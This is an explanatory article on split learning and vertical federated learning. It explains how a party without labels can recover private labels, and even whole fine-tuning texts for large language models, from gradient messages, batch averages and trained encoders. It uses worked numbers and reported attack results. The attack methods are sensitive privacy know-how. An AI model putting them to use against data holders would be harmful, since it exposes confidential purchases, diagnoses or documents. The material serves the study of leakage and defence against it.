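# How Training Objectives Reach Modules That Never See the Reward

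## What a module sees when a model is trained in parts

Many machine-learning systems consist of modules that work in sequence, each taking the output of the one before. A robot controller may have one module that interprets camera images and another that moves the arms. A research assistant may have a planner that decides what to look up, then a search engine, then a writer. Training such a system means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each module computes, to improve a score called the objective. The objective can be a loss to minimize, such as prediction error, or a reward to maximize. Often only the last module is trained directly on the objective, and the earlier ones change, if at all, in response to signals passed back from later modules.

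How much of the objective ends up in those earlier modules matters to anyone auditing such a system. If the system pursues something its makers did not intend, the auditor has to decide which parts to examine, and whether to include a module that never received the reward. Many of the relevant measurements come from research on data privacy, where two organisations train a single network together and each keeps some information private from the other.

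### One training step across the cut

*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. A media platform shows its users advertisements for a seller's products and charges the seller for each purchase that follows. The platform has the users' viewing records, but only the seller has the purchase labels (1 for a user who bought, 0 for one who did not), because the purchases happen on the seller's site. Both want a model that predicts purchases from viewing records, but neither will hand over its data.

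Split learning lets them train one anyway. They divide a neural network at a point known as the cut layer. The platform runs the lower part, the encoder *f*, which turns a viewing record *x* into a list of numbers, the features *f(x)*. The seller runs the upper part, the head *h*, which turns features into a prediction, so that the whole model is *h(f(x))*. (Many papers say "bottom model" and "top model".) Beforehand the two sides match their records to find the users they have in common, so each knows which user any row of numbers belongs to. One training step then goes like this:

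1. The platform computes *f(x)* for a batch of users and sends the features to the seller.
2. The seller computes a score *s = h(f(x))* for each user and converts it into a probability of purchase, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is −log *p* if the user bought and −log(1 − *p*) if not.
3. The seller differentiates the loss. With respect to the score, the derivative is simply *p − y*, where *y* is the label. The seller uses it to update the head.
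4. The seller also computes the gradient message, *g* = (*p − y*) · ∇*h*, where ∇*h* is the derivative of the score with respect to the features. This goes back to the platform.
5. The platform applies the chain rule. It multiplies *g* by the derivative of the features with respect to the encoder's own weights θ, and takes a small step of size η: θ ← θ − η (∂*f*/∂θ)ᵀ *g*.

Suppose the encoder produces two features, (0.5, 1.5), and the head computes twice the first minus the second. The score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. If the user bought, *p − y* is −0.62 and the gradient message is (−1.24, 0.62). The platform's update pushes the first feature up and the second down for this user, which raises the predicted probability. If the user had not bought, the message would have been (0.76, −0.38). The platform never receives *y*, the loss or the head, but the message depends on *y*. This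 makes label leakage possible, which is the recovery of labels by a party that never had them.

The seller sends a separate message for each user in the batch. Li and colleagues point out that the seller can't average or shuffle these messages before sending them, because the platform needs each one to work out its own update.

Splitting the network this way doesn't change what it learns. Gupta and Raskar (2018) introduced the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* and showed that sending gradients back through the two parts in turn is functionally identical to sending them back through the whole network. Given the same starting weights and the same order of data, both produce the same network. The gradient that crosses the cut is therefore exactly what an early layer of an undivided network receives, and the split only adds a place where someone can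 record it.

In Gupta and Raskar's basic scheme, which was meant to protect the raw data, the data owner also had the labels and sent them to the server with the features. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to hospitals and described further layouts. In the U-shaped layout, the data owner also keeps the last layers, so the labels never leave. In another, a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory each run an encoder on their own data about the same patients. This is a case of vertical federated learning, joint training by parties that hold different features, or the labels, of the same people. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it with *K* encoders. The label holder merges their features before the head, and each encoder gets its own gradient message in return.

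Firms that want to fine-tune a large language model but lack the hardware can now use the method too. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a U-shaped version in which the firm keeps the first and last layers and a rented server runs the large middle part, which is then the module without labels. The labels are sensitive because anyone who recovers them has the document. A language model trains to predict the next token of a text, so its labels are that text shifted by one position.

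### Four kinds of module

The platform's encoder learns from gradients sent by a head, but designers can also block gradients between modules. In robotics, they take a pretrained vision-language model as a backbone and attach a new module that produces arm movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that gradients from the untrained movement module made the robot worse at following language commands and slowed training. Their remedy includes a stop-gradient, which blocks gradients at a chosen point. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function sg, where sg(*x*) = *x* when the network computes forward and the derivative of sg(*x*) is zero when gradients come back. The movement module therefore gets the same numbers with or without the stop-gradient, but its gradients no longer reach the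 backbone.

The backbone in these robots still learns about the task because it receives full gradients from a second loss, which trains it to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. Finding a stop-gradient in a system shows only that one loss does not reach the module behind it, and other losses may still do so.

A frozen module's weights stay fixed during training, but gradients may still pass through it. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) presents a system called *Frozen*, in which a new image encoder feeds a pretrained language model. At every training step, gradients from the objective pass back through the language model to train the encoder, but the language model's weights don't change. Engineers often add an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a frozen model, so that training changes only the adapter.

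Gradients do not pass through other frozen modules. A search engine or a code interpreter has no derivative to compute, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) gives this as the reason ordinary backpropagation cannot train systems of interacting components end to end. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), reinforcement learning updates a robot's planner, while the perception modules, motion planners and movement models it calls remain fixed. Training can still change the inputs these tools receive, because the planner learns to call them differently.

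The planner in such a system belongs to the remaining kind of module, where the reward scales the updates but never appears in the input. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built a question-answering system from a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator, and trained only the planner. Its input is the question, a list of tools and a record of the run so far. At the end of a run, a judge model compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The system attempts each question several times, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successful runs get a weight of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. Every decision the planner made in a run gets that run's weight,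 and training makes decisions with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. The planner thus gets a single number per run, whereas the advertising platform's encoder receives a whole vector for each user. The rest of the planner's update comes from the text it wrote.

### Where the information sits, and what it is about

The messages a module receives, its weights and its outputs can each contain information about the objective. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Lou and colleagues, describes attacks on all three. Some attackers read labels from the gradients, some look for clusters in the features, and others fine-tune the trained encoder with a few labelled examples, which is called model completion.

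A platform that logs gradient messages, which exist only during training, might recover every label from them even if its encoder had barely changed. The frozen language model is the extreme case, because informative gradients pass through it without changing its weights. Someone may also be able to read a label from a module's outputs even though it didn't come from the objective. People who watch hiking videos probably buy more boots than other people, so features computed from viewing records will help predict boot purchases even before any training.

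The information may concern one example's label (this user bought boots) or the rule that assigns labels (people who watch hiking videos tend to buy boots). A network can learn the labels without learning a rule. Very large networks, for example, can fit randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule. An encoder that has learned the rule helps to predict labels for people outside the training set, about whom it never received a gradient message. Learning the rule is also different from having a goal, which is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. An encoder could represent the rule for boot purchases very accurately without doing anything to sell boots.

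### Bits, probes and ease of use

Mutual information puts a number on how much one variable reveals about another. For features *Z* and a label *Y* it is I(*Z*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*Z*), the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the features, both in bits. Say half of all users buy, so that H(*Y*) is 1 bit, and *Z* is a single yes-or-no feature:

- *Z* matches the label nine times in ten: H(*Y*|*Z*) = 0.47, so I(*Z*;*Y*) = 0.53 bits.
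- *Z* matches the label five times in ten: H(*Y*|*Z*) = 1, so I(*Z*;*Y*) = 0 bits.

The ceiling depends on how common purchases are. If one user in twenty buys, H(*Y*) is 0.29 bits. Always guessing "no" is then right 95% of the time but reveals nothing, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to leakage.

Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. If no two users on a list have the same viewing record, the records already determine the labels, because anyone with the full list could look them up. By the data processing inequality, a layer that works only on the previous layer's output cannot add information about the label. It can, however, make the existing information much easier to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, showed this by fitting a simple linear classifier at various depths of ResNet-50,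 an image classifier, to predict the image's class from the features there. The error fell from 99% on the raw input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Liu, Xu and colleagues report estimates of mutual information with the labels that rise from layer to layer within a single encoder. That rise must likewise come from what their estimator can extract. Where several parties' features merge, the mutual information itself can rise, because new data enter there. Usable information is the part of the information that a specified class of predictors can extract.

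Alain and Bengio called their small classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers. A stop-gradient, or some equivalent, keeps a probe's training from altering the network it measures. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they found that the random layers of the untrained network already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score on a trained encoder is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training unless the same encoder has also been probed untrained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend a control task, which means fitting the same probe to random labels and subtracting that accuracy, in case the probe is simply good at memorising. They warn that a property may be decodable from a layer even if nothing later in the network uses it. A poor score is also inconclusive, because *A Survey on the Linear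 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss structure that a more flexible one would find.

### Why privacy researchers took the measurements

Label holders had reason to ask what split learning gave away, because a purchase record has commercial value and a diagnosis is confidential. Neither raw features nor labels cross the cut, which made the method look safe at first, but the label holder does send gradients back. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether those gradients could leak labels.

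Li and colleagues defined their own measure, the leak AUC, because differential privacy, the usual tool for such questions, did not fit. Differential privacy hides whether any one person took part in a computation over many people, but here the platform picks the users in each batch and gets a separate message for each. The attacker gives every gradient message a score, and the leak AUC is the chance that a randomly picked buyer's message scores higher than a randomly picked non-buyer's. A value of 0.5 means that the score is useless, and 1 means that it separates the two groups completely. They allowed any scoring function, because a defence has to hold against whatever an attacker might try. This makes the test more thorough than one with a single kind of probe, but it has the same main limitation. The attacker works outside the encoder, and what an attacker can extract from a message may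 play no part in what the encoder computes.

The attacker in their set-up is "honest but curious", meaning that the platform follows the protocol and sends correct features but also tries to guess the labels. It may know general facts, for instance that buyers are a minority, but not any individual user's label. Some other studies give the attacker a small set of labelled examples or the exact class proportions, and some let it tamper with its own training procedure to make the head rely more heavily on its features. Leakage figures from different papers are comparable only where the attackers had similar knowledge and abilities.

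## What one gradient message reveals about a label

A gradient message depends on the features that the platform sent, the seller's head and the label. The platform already has the features. If it also had the head, it could compute the message that each possible label would produce and compare these with the one it received, so a single message would normally be enough to identify the label. Split learning withholds the head from the platform, but researchers have found several ways to infer labels without it.

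### Two labels: length and direction

Li and colleagues start from the formula for the message in the advertising example, *g* = (*p − y*) · ∇*h*. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, *p − y* is negative for every buyer and positive for every non-buyer.

Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of buying, and ∇*h* is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1:

- If the user bought, *g* = −0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.54, −0.72), with length 0.9.
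- If the user did not buy, *g* = 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.08), with length 0.1.

The buyer's message is nine times as long and points the opposite way. The platform knows neither *p* nor ∇*h*, so it can't interpret one message on its own, but it receives a message for every user and can compare them.

The simplest comparison uses the message's length, which Li and colleagues call the norm score. Buyers tend to get longer messages because purchases are hard to predict. If interested users buy one time in five and uninterested users never buy, a well-trained model gives each interested user a probability of 0.2. The gap between *p* and *y* is then 0.8 for interested users who buy, 0.2 for those who don't, and about zero for uninterested users. The length of ∇*h* could blur this pattern, but it doesn't depend on the label, and on Criteo, an advertising dataset with millions of examples, its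 distribution was similar for buyers and non-buyers. There, the norm score's leak AUC, the chance that a buyer's message is longer than a non-buyer's, was above 0.9 at every point Li and colleagues plotted in the first 500 training steps. Length is less useful when the two labels are equally common and hard to tell apart, because at *p* = 0.5 both messages have the same length.

The direction of a message doesn't have this weakness. The cosine of the angle between two users' messages equals the cosine between their two ∇*h* vectors, with the sign flipped if only one of them bought. If the head is a single linear layer, ∇*h* is the same for everyone, so all messages lie on one line, with buyers and non-buyers on opposite sides of zero. In a deeper head, ∇*h* varies between users, and comparing directions works only if any two of these vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. Li and colleagues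 measured these angles and found that they were below 90 degrees, which they attribute to activation functions such as ReLU, whose slope is never negative. Their measurement is better evidence than this explanation, which doesn't guarantee the result for every head because the weights between those activations can be negative.

To infer a label from gradient direction, the platform picks a user and counts how many other messages have a positive cosine similarity with that user's message. If more than half do, the user belongs to the larger group. Li and colleagues note that conversion rates rarely exceed 30%, so the larger group is almost certainly the non-buyers, and the platform doesn't need to know the exact rate.

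For their measurements, they also gave the attacker the true message of one randomly chosen buyer in each batch and scored the other messages by their cosine similarity to it. The leak AUC on Criteo was 1, meaning complete separation, at every step they plotted. They chose this stronger attacker because any defence that holds against it also holds against the counting method. The extra message probably adds little here. Once the messages fall into two opposed groups, the attacker only has to work out which group is the buyers, and can usually tell because purchases are rare.

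The label can also be read deeper inside the encoder. Li and colleagues trained a network to detect skin cancer, with the cut after the fourth convolutional layer. They applied the same two scores to the gradients that the platform computes at the encoder's first layer. Without protection, these gradients leaked the label consistently throughout training, even though the encoder's layers had transformed the message on its way back.

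### Reading signs when there is no head

Some vertical federated systems have no trainable head. Each party computes a score for every class, known as a logit, and the label holder adds up the parties' scores and converts the totals to probabilities. If *p* is the probability given to a class, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is *p* − 1 for the true class and *p* for every other class. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct, each party receives (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The only negative number marks the true class.

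Fu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* on six datasets, including photographs in 100 classes, questions from Yahoo Answers and images of breast tissue, and the accuracy was 1.0000 on every one. They had expected this because the method involves no estimation. The attack works only for training examples, since the label holder sends no gradients once training is over. An attacker who wants labels for other people can train a classifier on the stolen ones.

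### Many classes and an unknown head

A trainable head obscures these signs by mixing them with its own weights. If the head is one linear layer, the message is *g* = Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the list of weights that produces the score for class *j*. Someone who knows only this sum cannot directly see which term is negative, but two examples of the same class produce similar sums.

Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, based an attack on this similarity. Early in training with ten classes, the model gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the differences *p − y* are −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. These lists of differences have a cosine of 1 for two examples of the same class and −0.11 for two examples of different classes. Liu and Lyu treat the cosine between two gradient messages as equal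 to the cosine between the corresponding lists. This is exact only if the head's weights preserve angles, which random weights in a wide layer roughly do.

Their attacker needs one labelled example per class. It scales every message to length 1 and takes the messages of the labelled examples as the starting centres of clusters. It then assigns each remaining message to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until nothing changes. Every message in a cluster gets the label of the example that started it. Liu and Lyu ran the attack with the cut close to the output, where the head is smallest, and again with the cut right after the first layer, where almost the whole network belongs to the head:

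| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, cut at last layer | Accuracy, cut at first layer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.099 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.099 |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.497 |
| Histopathologic Cancer Detection | 2 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.100 |
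| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 1.000 | 0.221 | 0.009 |

With a long head, accuracy fell most on the photographs, especially on the dataset with 100 classes. Even there, it was more than 20 times that of random guessing.

Liu and Lyu recommend attacking early in training, because accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 fluctuated in later epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They put this down to shrinking gradients. Since the attack scales all messages to the same length, shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole reason. The directions change too. When the model is almost right, what is left of *p − y* depends on which wrong class gets the remaining probability. Take three photographs, and list the differences in the order cat, dog, deer:

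- a cat that looks slightly like a dog: (−0.01, 0.01, 0)
- a cat that looks slightly like a deer: (−0.01, 0, 0.01)
- a dog that looks slightly like a deer: (0, −0.01, 0.01)

The second list has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both the first and the third. Comparing these lists therefore gives a clustering algorithm no basis for grouping the second cat with the first cat rather than with the dog.

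### Learning a substitute head

An attacker can try to reconstruct the head instead of relying on similarity. In *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021), the platform records the features and the message for each example during training. Afterwards, it creates a substitute head with random weights and a random guess at every label. It computes the messages this head would send if the guesses were correct, then adjusts both the head and the guesses to bring those messages closer to the recorded ones.

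Many wrong combinations of head and labels can produce a reasonable match, so ExPLoit adds two requirements. The guessed labels must occur in the right proportions, which the attacker is assumed to know, and the substitute head must predict them confidently from the features. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests on CIFAR-10, ExPLoit labeled 99.96% of examples correctly, while UnSplit, a similar attack that only matches gradients, labeled 10.99% correctly, about the same as random guessing. The attacker cannot check how accurate the guessed labels are, so it repeats the procedure with up to 500 different settings and keeps the labels from the run that matched the gradients best.

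On CIFAR-100, which was harder, ExPLoit recovered 30.65% of the labels from the first epoch of training and 94.4% from the tenth. This is the reverse of Liu and Lyu's advice to attack early because, unlike their method, ExPLoit fits a single fixed head to messages that the seller computed while the real head was still changing. The real head changes less in later epochs, so a fixed copy fits better. Accuracy in the tenth epoch dropped to 65.74% when Kariyappa and Qureshi enlarged the real head by moving the cut to include convolutional layers, which the substitute lacked.

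ExPLoit uses the features as well as the messages, but most of its success can't be due to features clustering by class, which they can do without gradients. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, when the encoder's features were still poor, ExPLoit was 67.2 percentage points ahead of the next best attack in the comparison. The other attacks included clustering the features and model completion with a few labelled examples.

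The reported accuracy also overstates what the attacker learns. ExPLoit sorts examples into groups without identifying the class each group represents, and Kariyappa and Qureshi score it by clustering accuracy, which measures only the grouping. An attacker who wants actual diagnoses or purchases still has to work out which one each group represents.

In *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses gradients to match class names to clusters of its own data. It first forms the clusters without using any messages, then tries out different assignments of names. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares the gradients with those from the first round of real training. It keeps the assignment with the highest cosine similarity. Ten classes allow 3.6 million assignments, so *LEA* splits the problem into two-class comparisons, and the number of trials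 then grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes. The attack needs no labelled examples, but it depends on how well the attacker's data cluster. If the label holder has a trainable head, the attack also relies on the real and simulated heads starting with weights of the same sign. Jiang and colleagues make them all positive, whereas networks normally start with a mixture of positive and negative weights.

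### Labels inside a batch average

All of these gradient attacks except LEA use a separate message for each example. Some systems hide the individual messages with homomorphic encryption, which lets a party calculate with numbers it cannot read. That party multiplies the encrypted messages by its own derivatives, and a trusted third party decrypts only the resulting average gradient for the batch.

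Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, showed that averaging often fails to hide the labels. They studied systems without a trainable head, where the parties' scores are added up. Each party uses a set of weights to compute its score for a class. The total gradient for those weights is the sum, over the batch, of each user's derivative for that class times that user's features. The party knows the features and the total, so only the derivatives are unknown.

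Suppose a batch contains two users with features (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the total gradient is (−0.5, 0.3). Only the second user contributes to the second number, so that user's derivative must be 0.3. The first number is the sum of both derivatives, so the first user's must be −0.8. The derivative is negative only for users in the class, so the first user belongs to it and the second doesn't.

In general this is a set of linear equations. Liu, Zou and colleagues proved that it has a unique solution, which reveals every label, whenever the features of the examples in the batch are linearly independent. This requires a batch no larger than the number of features that enter the last layer. With bigger batches many solutions fit, but the attacker can rule out most of them because each example must have exactly one negative derivative and its derivatives must add up to zero. The attacker also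 needs only the signs of the derivatives. Liu, Zou and colleagues searched for solutions by adjusting guessed labels, and guesses at the other party's scores, until the simulated average matched the real one. Each party held half of every image. On CIFAR-10 they recovered 97.7% of the labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048. The figures for CIFAR-100 were 99.9% and 92.2%. More classes can make the task easier because fewer examples in a batch share a label, although recovery fell again when they used all 81 classes of another dataset.

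The party also uses the batch average to update its weights. With plain gradient descent, anyone who had the batch, the step size, and the party's model from before and after one update could calculate the average and look for the labels in it.

### Recovering whole texts

A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, and each label is one token out of tens of thousands. An attacker who doesn't know the model's head would have far more to work out than with CIFAR-100. But firms rarely train these models from scratch, and the weights they start from are often public.

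*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied the U-shaped layout with the server as the attacker. The client's head was the last five transformer layers and the final prediction step. The server knew the head's architecture and pretrained weights but not how fine-tuning had changed those weights. It used the pretrained head as a stand-in for the real one and started with a guessed probability for every token at every position. It then calculated the gradients these guesses would produce and adjusted the guesses until the gradients matched the ones it had received.

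The server receives separate gradients for each text, which gives it an advantage over attackers who see only the gradients for a model's weights, since those are summed over all the texts in a batch. The only quantity shared across the batch is the number of tokens by which the client divides the loss, and the server can count them because the client has to tell it which positions are padding. The server can therefore treat each text as a separate problem, but it has to fit all positions within a text together because the head's attention layers mix them.

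Miao and colleagues ran the attack every 50 steps during 600 steps of fine-tuning. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-LLM) and three datasets, one each of programming instructions, school mathematics problems and questions about everyday physics. They measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and is 1 for identical texts. Without a defence, the average score was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every model and dataset. The server recovered nearly all of the text even though its copy of the head was up to 600 steps out of date.

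The middle layers' features also contain information about the text, since the tokens to be predicted are later fed in as input. But the attack's scores fell sharply when the client distorted the gradients before sending them, so the attack does depend on the gradients. The results don't cover a head that the client had trained from scratch or fine-tuned for much longer.

### A test in which clustering failed

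Liu, Xu and colleagues report a very different result for clustering. They tested two kinds of gradient attack on systems in which several parties hold features. Reading the signs of logit gradients worked as well as before. They describe this method as generally limited to two classes, but Fu and colleagues had used it with up to 100. Clustering had very low accuracy, sometimes below random guessing, even in the simple case of two parties and MNIST. Its accuracy was similar whether they ran it early in training or at the end. They give no figures for this experiment.

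Liu and Lyu reached 0.999 on MNIST with nearly the whole network in the head, so a long head can't explain the disagreement. Liu and Lyu used a convolutional network, while Liu, Xu and colleagues used a fully connected one for MNIST. The two groups may also have treated the messages differently. Liu and Lyu scaled them to equal length and started each cluster from a labelled example, but Liu, Xu and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. Accuracy below random guessing could mean that the clusters had the wrong names, because an attack that groups the digits correctly but swaps the names of the threes and sevens gets all of those digits wrong. Finding the cause would require a test that varied these choices one at a time.

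Clustering is thus the least dependable of these methods, while the results that follow from arithmetic are reliable. A party that receives logit gradients can read the labels, even from a batch average if the batch is small enough. When a trainable head sits between the attacker and the logits, success depends on how much the attacker knows about the head. Public starting weights allowed attackers to recover whole documents. When the head was unknown, attacks worked well for two classes and for short heads, but less well for long heads with many classes. A failed attack in those cases is weak evidence that the messages are safe, since someone who knew the head could probably still read the labels.

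### Messages that leave no trace in the weights

Suppose ten users have identical viewing records, the model gives each a 10% chance of buying, and exactly one buys. With the head gradient from the earlier example, the buyer's message is (−0.54, −0.72) and each of the other nine is (0.06, 0.08), so anyone who logs the messages can see who bought. But the ten messages add up to zero. Because the users' records are identical, the resulting changes to the encoder also add up to zero, and the batch leaves its weights unchanged.

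With real data, the cancellation is rarely perfect, and whatever remains of one user's message is mixed with the effects of thousands of others. Conversely, when a model has learned to predict a label almost perfectly, the message for that example is close to zero, even though earlier messages may have changed the encoder a great deal. Measuring what the encoder has kept therefore requires testing the trained encoder itself.

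## What the trained encoder keeps

When training ends, the seller keeps the head and stops sending gradient messages. Unless the platform logged those messages, any information it still has from the purchase labels is in its encoder's weights. Researchers have looked for that information either by adding a new head and seeing how few labelled examples it needs, or by looking for groups in the encoder's features.

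### Model completion

Fu and colleagues introduced model completion as an attack by the party without labels. It works as follows:

1. The attacker follows the protocol throughout training and keeps its encoder.
2. It adds a few layers with random weights on top of the encoder, to serve as a new head.
3. It obtains a small number of labelled examples. A company might buy them from its own employees, for instance.
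4. It trains the encoder and the new head together on these examples and on many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled example, the current model guesses how likely each class is, and training pushes the model towards a more confident version of that guess.
5. It runs the completed model on its own data to predict labels, including those of people outside the training set.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 photographs down the middle and gave each of two parties one half. Each party used a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, as its encoder, and the label holder ran a four-layer head on the merged features. The attacker's encoder trained on 50,000 half-images without ever receiving a label. Fu and colleagues then completed the model. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a randomly initialised encoder of the same design. The table gives the percentage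 of images that each completed model classified correctly:

| Labelled examples | Trained encoder, training images | Trained encoder, test images | Random encoder, training images | Random encoder, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5 | 52.4 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 70.8 | 55.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| 120 | 84.1 | 63.1 | 18.7 | 18.5 |
| 320 | 85.4 | 63.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 |

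With the trained encoder, ten labelled photographs, one per class, were enough to label about two thirds of the training images correctly. Ten is far too few to train an image network from scratch, and the control barely beat the 10% expected from random guessing.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues, in *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss*, call this difference the bottom model advantage. It is the average drop in the attack's error from having the trained encoder, E[*R*(*A*(*D*)) − *R*(*A*(*D*, *f*))], where *D* is the attacker's data, *f* the encoder, *A* the attack and *R* its error. On Fu and colleagues' test images, the advantage is 46 percentage points with 40 labels and 32 points with 320. It shrinks because the extra labels help the attacker without the encoder more. An attacker with enough labels could train a good model without the encoder, so the encoder mainly reduces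 the number of labels the attacker needs.

The randomly initialised encoder used as a control has not been trained on photographs, so the trained encoder's advantage over it reflects everything learned in training, including edges and textures that would help with almost any task. An encoder trained on the same half-images without labels would be a stricter control. Researchers disagree about how much of the advantage comes from the labels.

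Fu and colleagues also completed models on five other datasets. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy of the original model on new examples, using both parties' data:

| Dataset | Classes | Labelled examples | Training examples (%) | New examples (%) | Original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 82.8 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 10 | 40 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 73.7 |
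| CIFAR-100 (photographs), top 5 | 100 | 400 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Yahoo Answers (questions) | 10 | 100 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Criteo (advertising) | 2 | 100 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Breast tissue images, F1 score | 2 | 70 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 83.4 |

"Top 5" counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. The F1 score combines the share of cancers the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the last three datasets, the attacker came within about eight points of the original model with half of the input data. The attacker's success depends on its share of the data, though. On Criteo, an attacker with an eighth of the input could hardly infer any labels, while one with more than 35% inferred them correctly over 65% of the time.

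### Training images and new images

With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, the completed model correctly labelled 80.2% of the training images but only 63.0% of the test images. An encoder that had learned only general features should do about equally well on both. The 17-point gap amounts to about 8,600 training images that the attacker labels correctly only because the encoder trained on them. Using 320 labels instead of 40 raised accuracy by 5.2 points on training images and 0.9 on test images, widening the gap. This suggests that the encoder retains information about individual training labels as well as general features.

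The gap almost disappears in the random-start control (17.0% against 16.8%), which is some evidence that the test images aren't simply harder. But a classifier this close to chance could hardly show a large gap even if they were.

The completion procedure may also contribute. It trains on unlabelled examples, and if these came from the training set, as seems likely, the completed model was trained further on those same images. The 40 labelled images can't explain much, since they make up less than 0.1% of the training set.

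Liu and Lyu found a similar gap when they applied their clustering method, with one labelled example per class, to the encoder's features instead of its gradients. With the cut at the last layer, it labelled 99.7% of CIFAR-10's training images correctly and 72.3% of its test images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 81.4% and 26.0%. Clustering trains nothing further, so these gaps must come from the features. However, Liu and Lyu's encoders contained almost the whole network, while Fu and colleagues' encoders sat below a four-layer head, so the size of the gap may differ between them.

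Work on neural collapse offers an explanation. In neural collapse, a classifier's features bunch tightly around one point per class late in training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that this happens reliably for training examples in many settings but not for test examples. If a cat in a training photograph looks like a dog, training on the label "cat" still places the photograph's features among those of other cats. The features of a similar photograph that the network has never seen may end up among those of dogs.

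Even so, the gap doesn't prove that the encoder stores labels one by one. It may have become better at picking out the animal in images it has seen hundreds of times, which would help with those images under other labels too. A direct test would be to mislabel some training images and see whether the completed model returns the wrong labels.

*Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment on Criteo. The attacker takes a batch of features, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores each user by the distance from the batch's average along that direction. It then splits the users into two groups by score and assumes that the smaller group is the buyers. The leak AUC was about 0.78 for the last two layers of the encoder. In another run, the label holder randomly flipped labels before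 computing the loss. At the setting used, standard randomised response flips about 38% of them. The leak AUC was still close to 0.75. If the encoder had memorised its training labels, it would have memorised the flipped ones, and the attack would have done much worse against the true labels.

On Criteo, the encoder seems to have learned mostly the rule for who buys. Fu and colleagues' results fit this, because their gap between training and new examples on Criteo was only 0.4 points. The gap was also about a point or less on Yahoo Answers and the breast tissue images. All the large gaps were on the three sets of everyday photographs.

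This also explains why features reveal less than gradients on Criteo. The gradient messages depend on each user's own label, and they separated buyers from non-buyers completely. An encoder that has learned only the rule gives similar features to two similar users even if just one of them bought. Sun and colleagues observed that the leak AUC never exceeded the whole model's AUC on test data, and argued that an encoder can't predict better than the encoder and head together. That limit doesn't hold for training examples that a network has memorised. Liu and Lyu recovered 99.7% of the CIFAR-10 training labels from the features, though the whole network classified only about 79% of new images correctly.

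### Labels of people outside the training set

The encoder remains available after training, unlike the gradient messages, and also works on new customers or patients. Zheng and colleagues point out that the head computes its prediction from the features, so the features must contain all the information in that prediction. The label holder fitted the head to the whole training set, but an attacker has only a few labels, so the attacker's success depends on how simply the features are arranged.

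After ordinary training, the encoder's feature vectors often group by class. Zheng and colleagues measured the angles between feature vectors on MNIST and found small angles within a class and large ones between classes. An attacker can then keep the encoder fixed and train only a new head, or cluster the features. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) also lists a more basic method that compares each feature vector with labelled reference vectors and picks the closest.

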